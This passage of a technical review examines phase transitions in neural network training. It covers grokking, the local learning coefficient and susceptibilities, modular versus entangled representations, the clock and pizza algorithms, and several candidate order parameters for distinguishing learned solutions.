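Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the delay varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. A second test on 60 networks like Chen and colleagues' toy model was inconclusive because the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the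 transitions.

A weak fit is not surprising, because in the physical law that inspired the test, the time to escape depends on the height of the barrier. A deep valley can take longer to reach than a shallow one if the barrier in front of it is higher. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barriers as future work. The analysis also left out the 332 networks that did not grok, so it could not test whether free energy predicts which solution a run finds.

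### Changing the LLC by changing the data

*Patterning*, by George Wang and Daniel Murfet, reports the strongest causal test so far. It uses the bracket task, in which a network can fit the training data by checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match (equal count), or by also checking that no bracket closes too early (nested). Wang and Murfet altered the training data to try to raise one rule's LLC, a measure of complexity, relative to the other's. They then retrained networks to see whether they avoided that rule.

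To choose the data, they used susceptibilities, which measure how a property of a network responds to a small change in the training data. For a training string x, the susceptibility is

χ_x = −Cov(L(w) − L(w*), ℓ_x(w) − L(w)),

where L is the average loss, ℓ_x is the loss on the string and w* are the trained weights. The covariance is taken over weights w that a sampler visits near w*. Suppose that the loss on a string rises less than average whenever the overall loss rises. Giving that string more weight then lets the sampler wander further, so the average rise in loss, from which researchers estimate the LLC, gets larger. Such a string has a positive susceptibility.

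Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks, ranging from those that followed equal count to those that followed the nested rule. They looked for strings whose susceptibility differed most between the two rules, and found two kinds:

- "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()()))).
- "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and brackets close too early through most of the string, as in )))(().

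Both rules reject every such string, so the correct labels can't be used to tell which rule the experimenters want. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each kind to make two altered training sets. They retrained 100 networks on each altered set and on the original, using ten initialisations and ten data orders. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test again used strings that only the nested rule rejects.

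| Training data | Change in LLC | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rose for nested networks, barely changed for equal-count networks | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fell for all, most for nested networks | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks ended at equal count, as predicted. More almost-equal strings shifted the results towards the nested rule, also as predicted. Wang and Murfet had meant to cause this shift by making equal count more complex, but the LLC fell for both rules, and more for the nested one. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes tiny changes.

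Another reason may be that the formula measures how the average of the original loss responds, while the LLC on the new data depends on the new loss. For a loss of ½aw², changing the data so that a increases keeps the sampler closer to the minimum, so the susceptibility is not zero, but the LLC is ½ for every value of a. A string can therefore have a large susceptibility without changing the LLC much.

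A simpler explanation for the retraining results is that the added strings made one rule easier to learn. In an almost-nested string, nothing closes too early until the last two symbols, so a network that checks for early closing has little evidence to use, while comparing the totals works as well as usual. In an almost-equal string, early closing is obvious and the totals differ by only two. Adding almost-nested strings should therefore favour the equal-count rule, and adding almost-equal strings should favour the nested rule. This explanation predicts the direction of both shifts without using the LLC.

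The two explanations could be compatible, since the LLC might measure how easy a rule is for the network to use. The susceptibilities also identified the useful strings without anyone first working out which cues mattered. But the experiment cannot show that the networks switched rules because the LLC changed. A better control would add strings that make early closing just as obvious but leave the difference in LLC between the two rules unchanged.

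The size of the second shift also fits poorly with the free-energy view, which implies that mixed outcomes should be rare. The networks trained on the almost-nested data all ended at one rule, but those trained on the almost-equal data averaged near 0.5. A partial shift is easier to explain if the data change each run's chance of entering one basin or the other.

Wang and Murfet also used susceptibilities to control the induction heads in the language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They identified tokens that continue a repeated sequence and changed how much these counted in the loss. Removing the strongest examples from the loss almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Quadrupling their weight made the heads form sooner and often produced three instead of one or two. These results show that the method can find the data behind a known mechanism. They are weaker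 evidence about the LLC, because a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated sequences when doing so doesn't lower its loss.

### Choices that the LLC cannot explain

SGD can also clearly favor one solution over another with the same loss and LLC. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained linear networks to copy their input when the training labels contain random noise. In the smallest version, the network multiplies its input by two numbers, a and b. Any pair with ab = 1 is correct, including (1, 1) and (2, ½). These pairs form a curve, and every point on it has an LLC of ½, because the loss rises quadratically when the weights move off the curve and stays constant when they move along it.

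The runs quickly reached the curve and then drifted along it until they settled at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Arditi and colleagues explain this by the size of SGD's steps. To a first approximation, SGD with learning rate η behaves like smooth descent on

average loss + (η/4) · (average squared length of the batch gradient).

On the curve, the only error is the noise ε in the label. For an input x, the gradient has components −2εbx and −2εax, and if ε and x both have variance 1, its average squared length is 4(a² + b²). This is 17 at (2, ½) and 8 at (1, 1), the lowest value possible when ab = 1. The extra term is also inversely proportional to the batch size, so the pull along the curve depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which acts as temperature elsewhere.

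The free-energy view could also explain the preference for these two points, because the band of good weights is widest there and the posterior therefore favours them too, through the constant c in the volume law. But this explanation fails for larger networks, where the choice of solution depends on the gradient noise. When the noise was stronger in some directions than in others, the first layer of the trained network stretched its inputs in proportion to the fourth root of the noise variance, so a direction with 16 times the noise variance was stretched twice as much. Uneven noise adds only a constant to the average loss, so the LLC and the volume of good weights stay the same. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) describes a related general result: with a fixed learning rate, SGD spends most of its time where a quantity that depends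 on both the loss and the noise is lowest.

All the solutions on Arditi and colleagues' curve compute the same function, so they arguably belong to one phase. The learning rate can also affect whether a network generalises at all. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) reports that networks trained on 20% of the sums modulo 127 found a generalising solution at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but a non-generalising one at 0.005. The proposed explanation is that small steps keep a run inside the generalising basin and large steps take it out. If the learning rate acted only as a temperature, and the generalising solution had the lower LLC, a higher rate should not have favoured memorising. The result is only suggestive without LLC estimates for both solutions.

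### A test that would separate the views

To test between the two views, researchers would need solutions that have equal losses, known but different LLCs, and a barrier between them. They would then train from many starting points at several noise levels. Chen and colleagues' polygons have known LLCs but unequal losses. The two bracket rules both fit the training data, but researchers can only estimate their LLCs.

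Setting a = 1 in Carroll's example of two merging minima gives a loss that shows what to look for:

L(w) = (w − 1)²(w + 1)⁴.

Both minima have zero loss, but the LLC is ½ at w = 1 and ¼ at w = −1. The barrier between them is about 1.40 high. Suppose the noise acts like heat at temperature T.

| Temperature T | Equilibrium odds for w = −1 | Barrier height divided by T |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | About 4.5 to 1 | 7 |
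| 1/100 | About 9 to 1 | 140 |

At T = 1/5, the barrier multiplies the escape time by e⁷, or about 1,100, so a long run would cross back and forth and its starting point would stop mattering. At T = 1/100, the factor is e¹⁴⁰, so a run that starts at w = 1 will stay there, even though the equilibrium preference for the lower LLC is stronger. The LLC predicts the outcome at the higher temperature but not at the lower one, although the loss is the same.

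In a real network, the two views would predict different results for three kinds of change:

| Change | Free-energy view | Path view |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | No effect on the final proportions, if runs are long enough | Different final proportions |
| Tenfold lower temperature | Odds for the lower LLC rise by a factor of about 10^Δλ | Runs take much longer to switch, or never do |
| Uneven label noise, with the loss surface unchanged | No effect | Proportions may change |

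The second row is the most precise test because the free-energy view makes a numerical prediction. If two solutions' LLCs differ by 2, the odds of finding the one with the lower LLC should rise a hundredfold for each tenfold drop in temperature. The test requires training until runs that started in different basins end in each solution in the same proportions. If that takes impractically long, the LLC could still describe the solutions, but it would not predict which one a run finds.

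Deep linear networks are a good place to start because their exact LLCs are known. Starting runs from both solutions would also test Wang and Jacot's result that some jumps between solutions go only one way. If a network can lose a feature but not regain it, the proportions in each solution may settle without matching the predicted odds, so agreement between different starting points would not by itself confirm the free-energy view.

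## Are modular and entangled solutions separate phases?

The solutions compared so far give different outputs on at least some inputs, but two networks can also give the same output on every input and still work differently inside. In a modular network, each part handles one aspect of the task. In an entangled network, each aspect is spread across several parts and mixed with others, so changing one part disturbs several aspects. Test accuracy depends only on outputs, so it cannot distinguish modular networks from entangled ones.

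*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two faults in a network's representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept, such as addition, through several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour in an image also change the foliage in the background. A unified factored representation has neither fault. The paper hypothesises that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, even in networks that perform perfectly.

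### Two networks that draw the same skull

Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden neuron's output at every pixel shows what that neuron contributes to the picture.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm then varied the weights and wiring of the networks that generated them. Nobody set an overall target. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and one lineage led to a picture of a skull.

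Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, then gave those layers new random weights and trained them for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. Both networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden neurons differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular, finely detailed patterns, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output.

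Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network that draws a skull, one weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, one weight swings the stem without moving the fruit. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the picture, and weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The published examples are a selection, but they tried to show both kinds of network at their best and released the full set.

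The trained network might look disordered only because its concepts correspond to combinations of neurons instead of single ones. To check, Kumar and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation in each layer, which looked only slightly more orderly. When they changed weights along random directions, the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained one still fell apart. Networks made only of standard ReLU neurons were disordered too. So the difference probably doesn't come from the choice of coordinates or from Picbreeder's unusual mix of neuron types, though Kumar and colleagues judged all of this by eye.

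### From pictures to generalisation

Kumar and colleagues argue that these differences matter for generalisation, creativity and further learning. Where training data are sparse, a network has to apply principles it learned elsewhere, and a principle split into narrow mechanisms may not work there. To invent a new face, a network needs to have captured what faces have in common. Further training moves a network through nearby weight settings, so a network that draws a skull should be easier to build on if small weight changes produce other skulls rather than broken ones.

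The picture networks cannot test the claim about generalisation, because they were trained on the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues therefore use examples from large models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, ChatGPT's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. Fractured representations would explain these errors, but uneven training data would too.

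### Search procedure, depth and width

The search procedure may explain the difference, since evolution produced one skull and gradient descent produced the other. Kumar and colleagues consider the order of discovery more important. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps, long before they looked like a skull, and later changes built on that symmetry. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same kind of evolution but made a Picbreeder image the explicit target. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, although size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

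*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilds Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of human visitors. The rebuild is meant to recreate the conditions of the search, not necessarily the quality of the representations, so it does not settle the question.

These comparisons fit the path view, but they offer a choice between procedures and not a quantity that researchers can vary gradually. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, varied the networks' shape instead. They trained networks on the same Picbreeder images and removed neurons whose outputs closely resembled those of others in the same layer. Then they changed each remaining weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull:

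score = weights that pass this test ÷ all non-zero weights.

The score peaked at a number of layers that depended on the picture, and fell quickly in shallower and deeper networks. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored 0 on every picture, while those pruned by the paper's method scored at least 0.05. The score therefore seems to depend on which connections remain, not only on how many.

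But this score measures tolerance to damage more than modularity. A weight that has no effect passes the test. A network that fails to draw a recognisable skull also scores 0, however well organised it is. Do and colleagues accept that the score is imperfect, and rely on its agreement with what they see in the hidden neurons.

Their second experiment comes closer to a phase diagram. The input consists of three on-off switches, and each switch adds one pattern of stripes to the output. If r_p is the correlation between a neuron's activity and switch p, the neuron's selectivity is

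largest r_p² ÷ sum of all r_p².

Selectivity is 1 for a neuron that follows one switch and ⅓ for a neuron that follows all three equally. Do and colleagues averaged it over the first hidden layer, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and classed networks above 0.6 as compositional. For example, correlations of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 give a selectivity of ⅔, or 0.5 after rescaling, which is below the cutoff.

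With ten runs at each setting, the share of compositional networks was highest at a width of six neurons and fell steadily in wider networks. It peaked less sharply with depth, at two to four layers. Width therefore acts as a control parameter, but the networks do not seem to form two distinct groups. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75 changed the share of compositional networks, so some must have scored between those values. The measure also detects only entanglement, so a fractured network, meaning one with several separate mechanisms for the same switch, could still score 1.

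Do and colleagues attribute the effect of width to volume. As a network widens, compositional solutions make up a smaller fraction of the low-loss weight settings. This resembles the entropy part of the free-energy view. They say that the fraction approaches 1 at the best width, which would make every successful run compositional, but in their table it is at most 0.0026 at that width. They also found that the loss is flatter around compositional solutions. The LLC would be a safer comparison than curvature because rescaling does not affect it.

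A network that draws only one skull also gains little from representing what skulls have in common. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a single network on two skulls, then four, then very many. The network might switch to a unified representation, perhaps through something like grokking, or it might accumulate more fractured ones. Do and colleagues fitted three pictures with one network and found that the orderly structure disappeared, but three pictures are too few to rule out a switch with many more.

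### A loss that rewards regular activity

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that minimising training error alone systematically produces fractured, entangled representations. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried adding a second term to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error comes from a second network, which Sheppard and colleagues call a unified factored organiser (UFO). It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Depending on the version, the input is either one neuron's activity across the training examples or a whole layer's activity on one example. The UFO reconstructs regular patterns more accurately than irregular ones, so the main network can lower its loss by making its activity more regular.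 Making the activity weaker doesn't help, because Sheppard and colleagues first rescale it to a standard size.

The two networks take turns training. If the autoencoder were trained on all the activity, it would gradually learn to rebuild the irregular patterns too. Sheppard and colleagues therefore train it only on the activity it already rebuilds best, which they call selective training.

In networks trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, the UFO made hidden neurons more symmetric and more closely related to the butterfly's shape, so gradient descent can find more orderly solutions without evolution or human breeders. But the results varied with the seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. In the single-neuron version, many neurons showed redundant patterns. A low reconstruction error can therefore come from repetition, so it does not show that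 a network handles each concept only once.

To measure an effect on learning, Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on division modulo 97 with half of the problems held out. The table shows the median number of steps, over eight seeds, to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out problems. All runs used a weight decay of 0.03.

| Autoencoder | Applied to each layer's neurons | Applied to individual attention weights |
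|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Random and never trained | 41,000 | Only one of eight runs succeeded |
| Trained on all activity | 59,000 | 38,000 |
| Trained selectively | 31,000 | 8,000 |

Without weight decay, selective training on attention weights cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of the eight runs did not generalise within four million steps.

The speed-up is large, but a learned notion of regularity may not explain all of it. For layers of neurons, even a random autoencoder more than halved the time, perhaps because it forces the activity into a few dimensions. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the UFO by trial and error but kept weight decay at 0.03, where grokking is slow, so stronger weight decay might shrink the speed-up. They counted only the main network's training steps, which leaves out the computation needed to run the second network.

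The strength λ could be the control parameter of a phase diagram. But each version used one final value of λ, so the experiments cannot show whether regularity rises gradually or jumps as λ increases. The grokking runs also measure how soon networks generalise, not whether they end up modular. Sheppard and colleagues say the field needs better measures of fractured and entangled representations. They mention a 2026 thesis by Kevin Xu that applies total variation, a measure of how much an image changes from pixel to pixel, to hidden neurons. Total variation would detect the trained skull's fine detail, but a smooth pattern can still mix two concepts.

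### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have better measures for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms in networks that add modulo 59. Both represent numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

The clock algorithm, which *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* had already described, adds the two angles. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points. On a 12-hour face, the pairs 1 and 5 and 2 and 4 both add up to 6, and their midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The pair 7 and 11 also adds up to 6 on the clock, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can determine the answer from the line.

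This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and the midpoint of 2 and 8 is too, although the answers differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. One way to do it uses

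|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

which doubles the midpoint's angle, so that opposite directions give the same answer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by checking every input, without working out how the neurons achieve it.

For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores, where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle:

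- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock and pizza scores are both highest at the correct answer, but the pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues measure this with distance irrelevance, which is the spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, is close to 1 when small changes to the two inputs affect the output in the same way.

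| Example network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary attention (clock) | 0.85 | 0.33 |

The control parameter α was the proportion of learned attention, with constant attention making up the remaining 1 − α. Runs mostly used the pizza algorithm when α was low and the clock when it was high. The α at which runs switched rose with the network's width, and the boundary on the diagram was almost a straight line.

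Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp in their introduction but later describe a continuous change with possible hybrids, which might use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Such a network could score halfway between the two even though each circle uses only one algorithm. Measuring each circle separately would show whether there are two distinct states. Setting α to 0 also removes the attention that the clock needs for multiplication, so part of the switch may reflect what the network can compute rather than which of two available solutions training tends to reach.

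The diagram also leaves out most of the runs. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy represented the numbers as circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, so modular addition has more than two kinds of solution.

Later papers dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. In one pizza network, a group of neurons responds to answers spaced about four apart. Other groups use other spacings, and the combined scores of all the groups single out the correct answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues,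 2025) compared hundreds of circuits by studying all the neurons behind each representation as a group. It found equivalent shapes with constant and learned attention, and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm.

If a phase is a class of solutions that share large-scale properties, whether the clock and the pizza are one phase or two depends on which property is used. Their representations have the same shape, but they differ in distance irrelevance. Separating them by distance irrelevance is useful if it predicts something else about the networks, as it did in the two examples that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely. When they kept only the three main circles in each network, accuracy stayed at 100% in the clock network but fell to 91.4% in the pizza network.

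## Which measurements tell the phases apart?

Because the choice of order parameter can decide how many phases researchers find, as with the clock and the pizza, it helps to compare the candidates by four questions:

- Can researchers compute it without held-out data?
- Does it keep its value when the same function is written with other weights?
- Does it separate solutions with equal training loss?
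- Does it change before the network's behaviour does?

A measure needs to stay the same only under trivial rewrites of a network, such as reordering the neurons in a layer or rescaling their weights. The two networks that draw the same skull compute almost the same function, but a measure that gave them equal values would be useless for studying modularity.

### Sharpness

Sharpness is how strongly the loss curves around the trained weights. Researchers usually measure it by the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, or by its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. In a flat solution, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, so the weights can be described in fewer bits, which suggests that the solution overfits less.

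Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that sharpness depends on which weights are used to represent a function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by any positive α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z).

Take the network b · ReLU(ax) with positive weights and a single training example, x = 1 with target 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every point with ab = 1 fits perfectly. At these points the Hessian is

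| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | a² |

and its trace is a² + b². The trace is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although both networks give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, has an equivalent whose largest eigenvalue is as large as you like.

The total volume of good weights is not a helpful measurement. In the example, the weights with loss below a small ε form a strip along the whole curve, and the strip's area between a = 1 and a = A is 2√(2ε) · ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. The LLC depends only on a bounded neighbourhood of each point, and it is ½ everywhere on the curve. Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates do not alter the LLC. Estimating it takes more care because the sampler moves in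 the original coordinates. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that estimates stay constant under rescaling factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, as long as the sampler adapts its steps to the scale of each direction.

Other papers redefine sharpness to address rescaling. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all rescaled and reordered versions of a network as one point and defines flatness at that point. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which depends only on their relative sizes, so rescaling a whole layer does not change that layer's value. It also points out that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalisation.

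Relative flatness, proposed by Petzka and colleagues, weights the curvature by the size of the weights. For a layer with output weights w_s, it is

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · Tr(H_s,s′),

where the sum runs over pairs of outputs and H_s,s′ holds the curvatures for that pair. In the example there is one output weight, b, with curvature a², so κ = b²a² = 1 everywhere on the curve. Despite the name, a low value means a flat solution.

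Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, measured relative flatness while transformers grokked modular arithmetic. It stayed high during memorisation and fell sharply only when generalisation began. They also measured neural collapse, in which the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean. Their clustering measure, the spread within classes divided by the squared distance between class means, began to fall earlier, during memorisation.

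They then intervened by adding terms to the loss. Networks generalised just as well when one term prevented the clustering, but a term that penalised flat solutions delayed generalisation, even in image classifiers and language models that do not normally grok. This is better evidence than a correlation, though pushing weights towards sharp regions might also slow learning for other reasons. Han and colleagues add that flatness does not guarantee generalisation, because a flat network whose features do not represent the wider data will still fail on new inputs.

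The plain Hessian trace can still be informative within a single run. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, it showed some of the stage boundaries that the LLC did, but not the one before the previous-token heads formed. It also kept rising after the LLC had mostly levelled off. In grokking, too, the two measures diverged only late.

### Synergy between neurons

Synergy is information that several variables carry jointly but not separately. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, proposed it as an early sign of grokking. They used the O-information of n variables,

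Ω = (n − 2) · H(Z) + Σ_j [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)],

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. Positive values mean that redundancy dominates, and negative values that synergy does.

Suppose A and B are independent fair coin flips, and C is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of these variables are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. All three variables together have an entropy of 2 bits, each alone has 1, and each pair has 2, so Ω = 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1. Three copies of the same coin flip give Ω = 1 + 3(1 − 1) = +1.

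Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, with five seeds per setting. They grouped the neurons into ten clusters and searched every combination of clusters for the lowest and highest Ω. At a weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose to an early peak, fell while the network overfitted, and rose again before held-out accuracy improved. At 2.0, the early peak was larger and the network generalised straight after it. At 10 and 50, synergy was lower and the networks never grokked.

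They suggest that an early peak might predict grokking, but say that confirming this would take more models and statistical tests. Across the four values of weight decay, the weight decay itself predicts the outcome as well as the peak does. The clustering is also a weak point, because rescaling a neuron can change which neurons end up in the same cluster. Rescaling does not affect the entropy estimates, which use only the ranks of the activations.

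### Mutual information with the input

The mutual information between an input X and a hidden neuron's activation T is the number of bits that T reveals about X:

I(X;T) = Σ P(t,x) · log₂[P(t,x) / (P(t)P(x))].

Activations are continuous, so researchers sort them into bins before measuring how much information they carry about the input. With four equally likely inputs, a neuron carries 2 bits if its activations fall into four separate bins, and 1 bit if they fall into two bins with two inputs in each.

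de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, measured this in transformers trained without weight decay on division modulo 96 and on combining permutations of five objects. In both tasks the information rose while the network fitted the training data and fell as it generalised. In the division task, training error vanished at about 5,000 steps, roughly when the information peaked and held-out loss began to improve, but accuracy on new problems took until about 100,000 steps to reach its maximum. They interpret the fall as the network forgetting irrelevant details, and describe this as a plausible reading that needs more work.

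The measure depends on how the activations are binned. Suppose a ReLU neuron gives 0.1, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.2 on the four inputs. Bins of width 1 yield 1 bit. If we multiply the neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the activations become 1, 2, 11 and 12, and the same bins yield 2 bits. Bins that stretch with each neuron's range avoid this, but the number of bins still affects the result.

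### Similarity and entropy of attention heads

Researchers can measure attention far more cheaply, because a transformer computes its attention weights anyway. In May 2026, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* proposed two quantities:

- s̄, the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of two heads in the same layer, averaged over all pairs and layers;
- σ_H, the standard deviation across heads of the entropy of their attention, averaged over layers.

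If one head attends only to the first of three tokens, with weights (1, 0, 0), and another attends equally to all three, their similarity is 1/√3, or 0.58. Their entropies are 0 and ln 3, so σ_H is 0.55. If the second head instead attends only to the second token, the similarity is 0 because the heads attend to different tokens, and σ_H is 0 because they are equally focused.

In transformers learning addition modulo 97, s̄ rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking, then fell to 0.88 while accuracy held steady. In the collapsed state, where all heads are identical, s̄ is 1 and σ_H is 0. Computing both every ten steps added about 3% to the training time. A single reading of s̄ can be misleading, because it is 0.93 both before grokking and during the later fall.

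The paper compared σ_H with the LLC at 11 checkpoints from one run. The correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.82), which is compatible with either no relation or a strong one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent. The paper presents this as a benchmark against the refined LLC, which assigns values to separate components, but it reports only a single LLC curve for each checkpoint.

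These measures have other limits. Resetting two of the eight heads lowered the later peak in σ_H, but every network still grokked. The paper also tested whether measurements at epoch 1,000 could predict which runs would keep generalising. On 50 runs with new weight decays, the best classifier scored 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was below the threshold of 0.85 set beforehand, even though the classifier also used weight decay and held-out accuracy. The measures are also undefined for networks without attention heads, some of which grok.

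### Why one number may not be enough

Different solutions can have the same LLC. For example, a solution with loss a² + b⁴ and one with loss a⁴ + b² both have an LLC of ¾, but the weight that needs to be set more precisely is a in the first and b in the second. The direction in which the LLC changes can also be ambiguous. It mostly rose as the language model of Hoogland and colleagues acquired new structure, but in *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers* it fell as the attention heads of a small transformer specialised.

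Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, gave each component its own value. They held all other weights fixed and defined

λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0,

where vol(t) is the volume of settings of the component V that raise the loss on data q′ by less than t. For the two solutions above, the refined values for a and b are (½, ¼) and (¼, ½), which tells them apart. The values do not always add up to the whole. For the loss (ab)² at a = b = 0, changing either weight alone never raises the loss, so both refined values are 0, while the full LLC is ½.

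They applied this to the 16 attention heads of the language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They clustered the heads by how their refined LLCs changed over training, and the clusters matched the types they had identified separately from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that memorised many common word sequences had high refined LLCs, and heads that carried out simple procedures, such as matching brackets, had low ones. The values at the end of training alone were not enough to cluster the heads confidently.

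Measuring the refined LLC on different data separated the heads further. The model's two induction heads had nearly equal values on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Removing that head harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters most, which suggests that it partly specialises in code. As with the ordinary LLC, the ranking of these estimates is more reliable than their size.

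Susceptibilities extend this from a list to a table. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, mixed a small share h of other data into the training distribution and asked how a component's average loss would respond:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ_C⟩/dh at h = 0.

Here φ_C is the rise in loss when only the component C varies, and the average is over the posterior near the trained weights. Researchers can estimate this average by sampling, as in the bracket experiment. Relative to the average token, a negative value suggests that a head helps predict a token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction.

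Baker and colleagues arranged the values in a matrix with tokens as rows and heads as columns. In each layer, a single direction accounted for over 95% of the variation. The next direction accounted for under 2% but identified the heads involved in induction, so a summary that kept only the dominant direction would have missed the induction circuit.

### Four seeds with the same large-scale layout

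*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) used susceptibilities to compare four copies of this language model that differed only in their initial weights and data order. Each token in its context has a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The paper plotted the lists for about 260,000 tokens from each copy using UMAP, a method that places similar lists close together.

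Different heads did the same jobs in runs with different seeds. In the table, 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Seed | Attend to previous token | Attend to current token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Yet the four plots had much the same layout. All were long and thin, with tokens arranged along the length by their average susceptibility. Across the width, repeated patterns lay on one side and word endings on the other. All four also had a "spacing fin", a protruding group of spaces that follow other spaces. They differed most clearly in how this fin developed. In two seeds it separated from the main body during training and later rejoined it, and in the other two it never separated.

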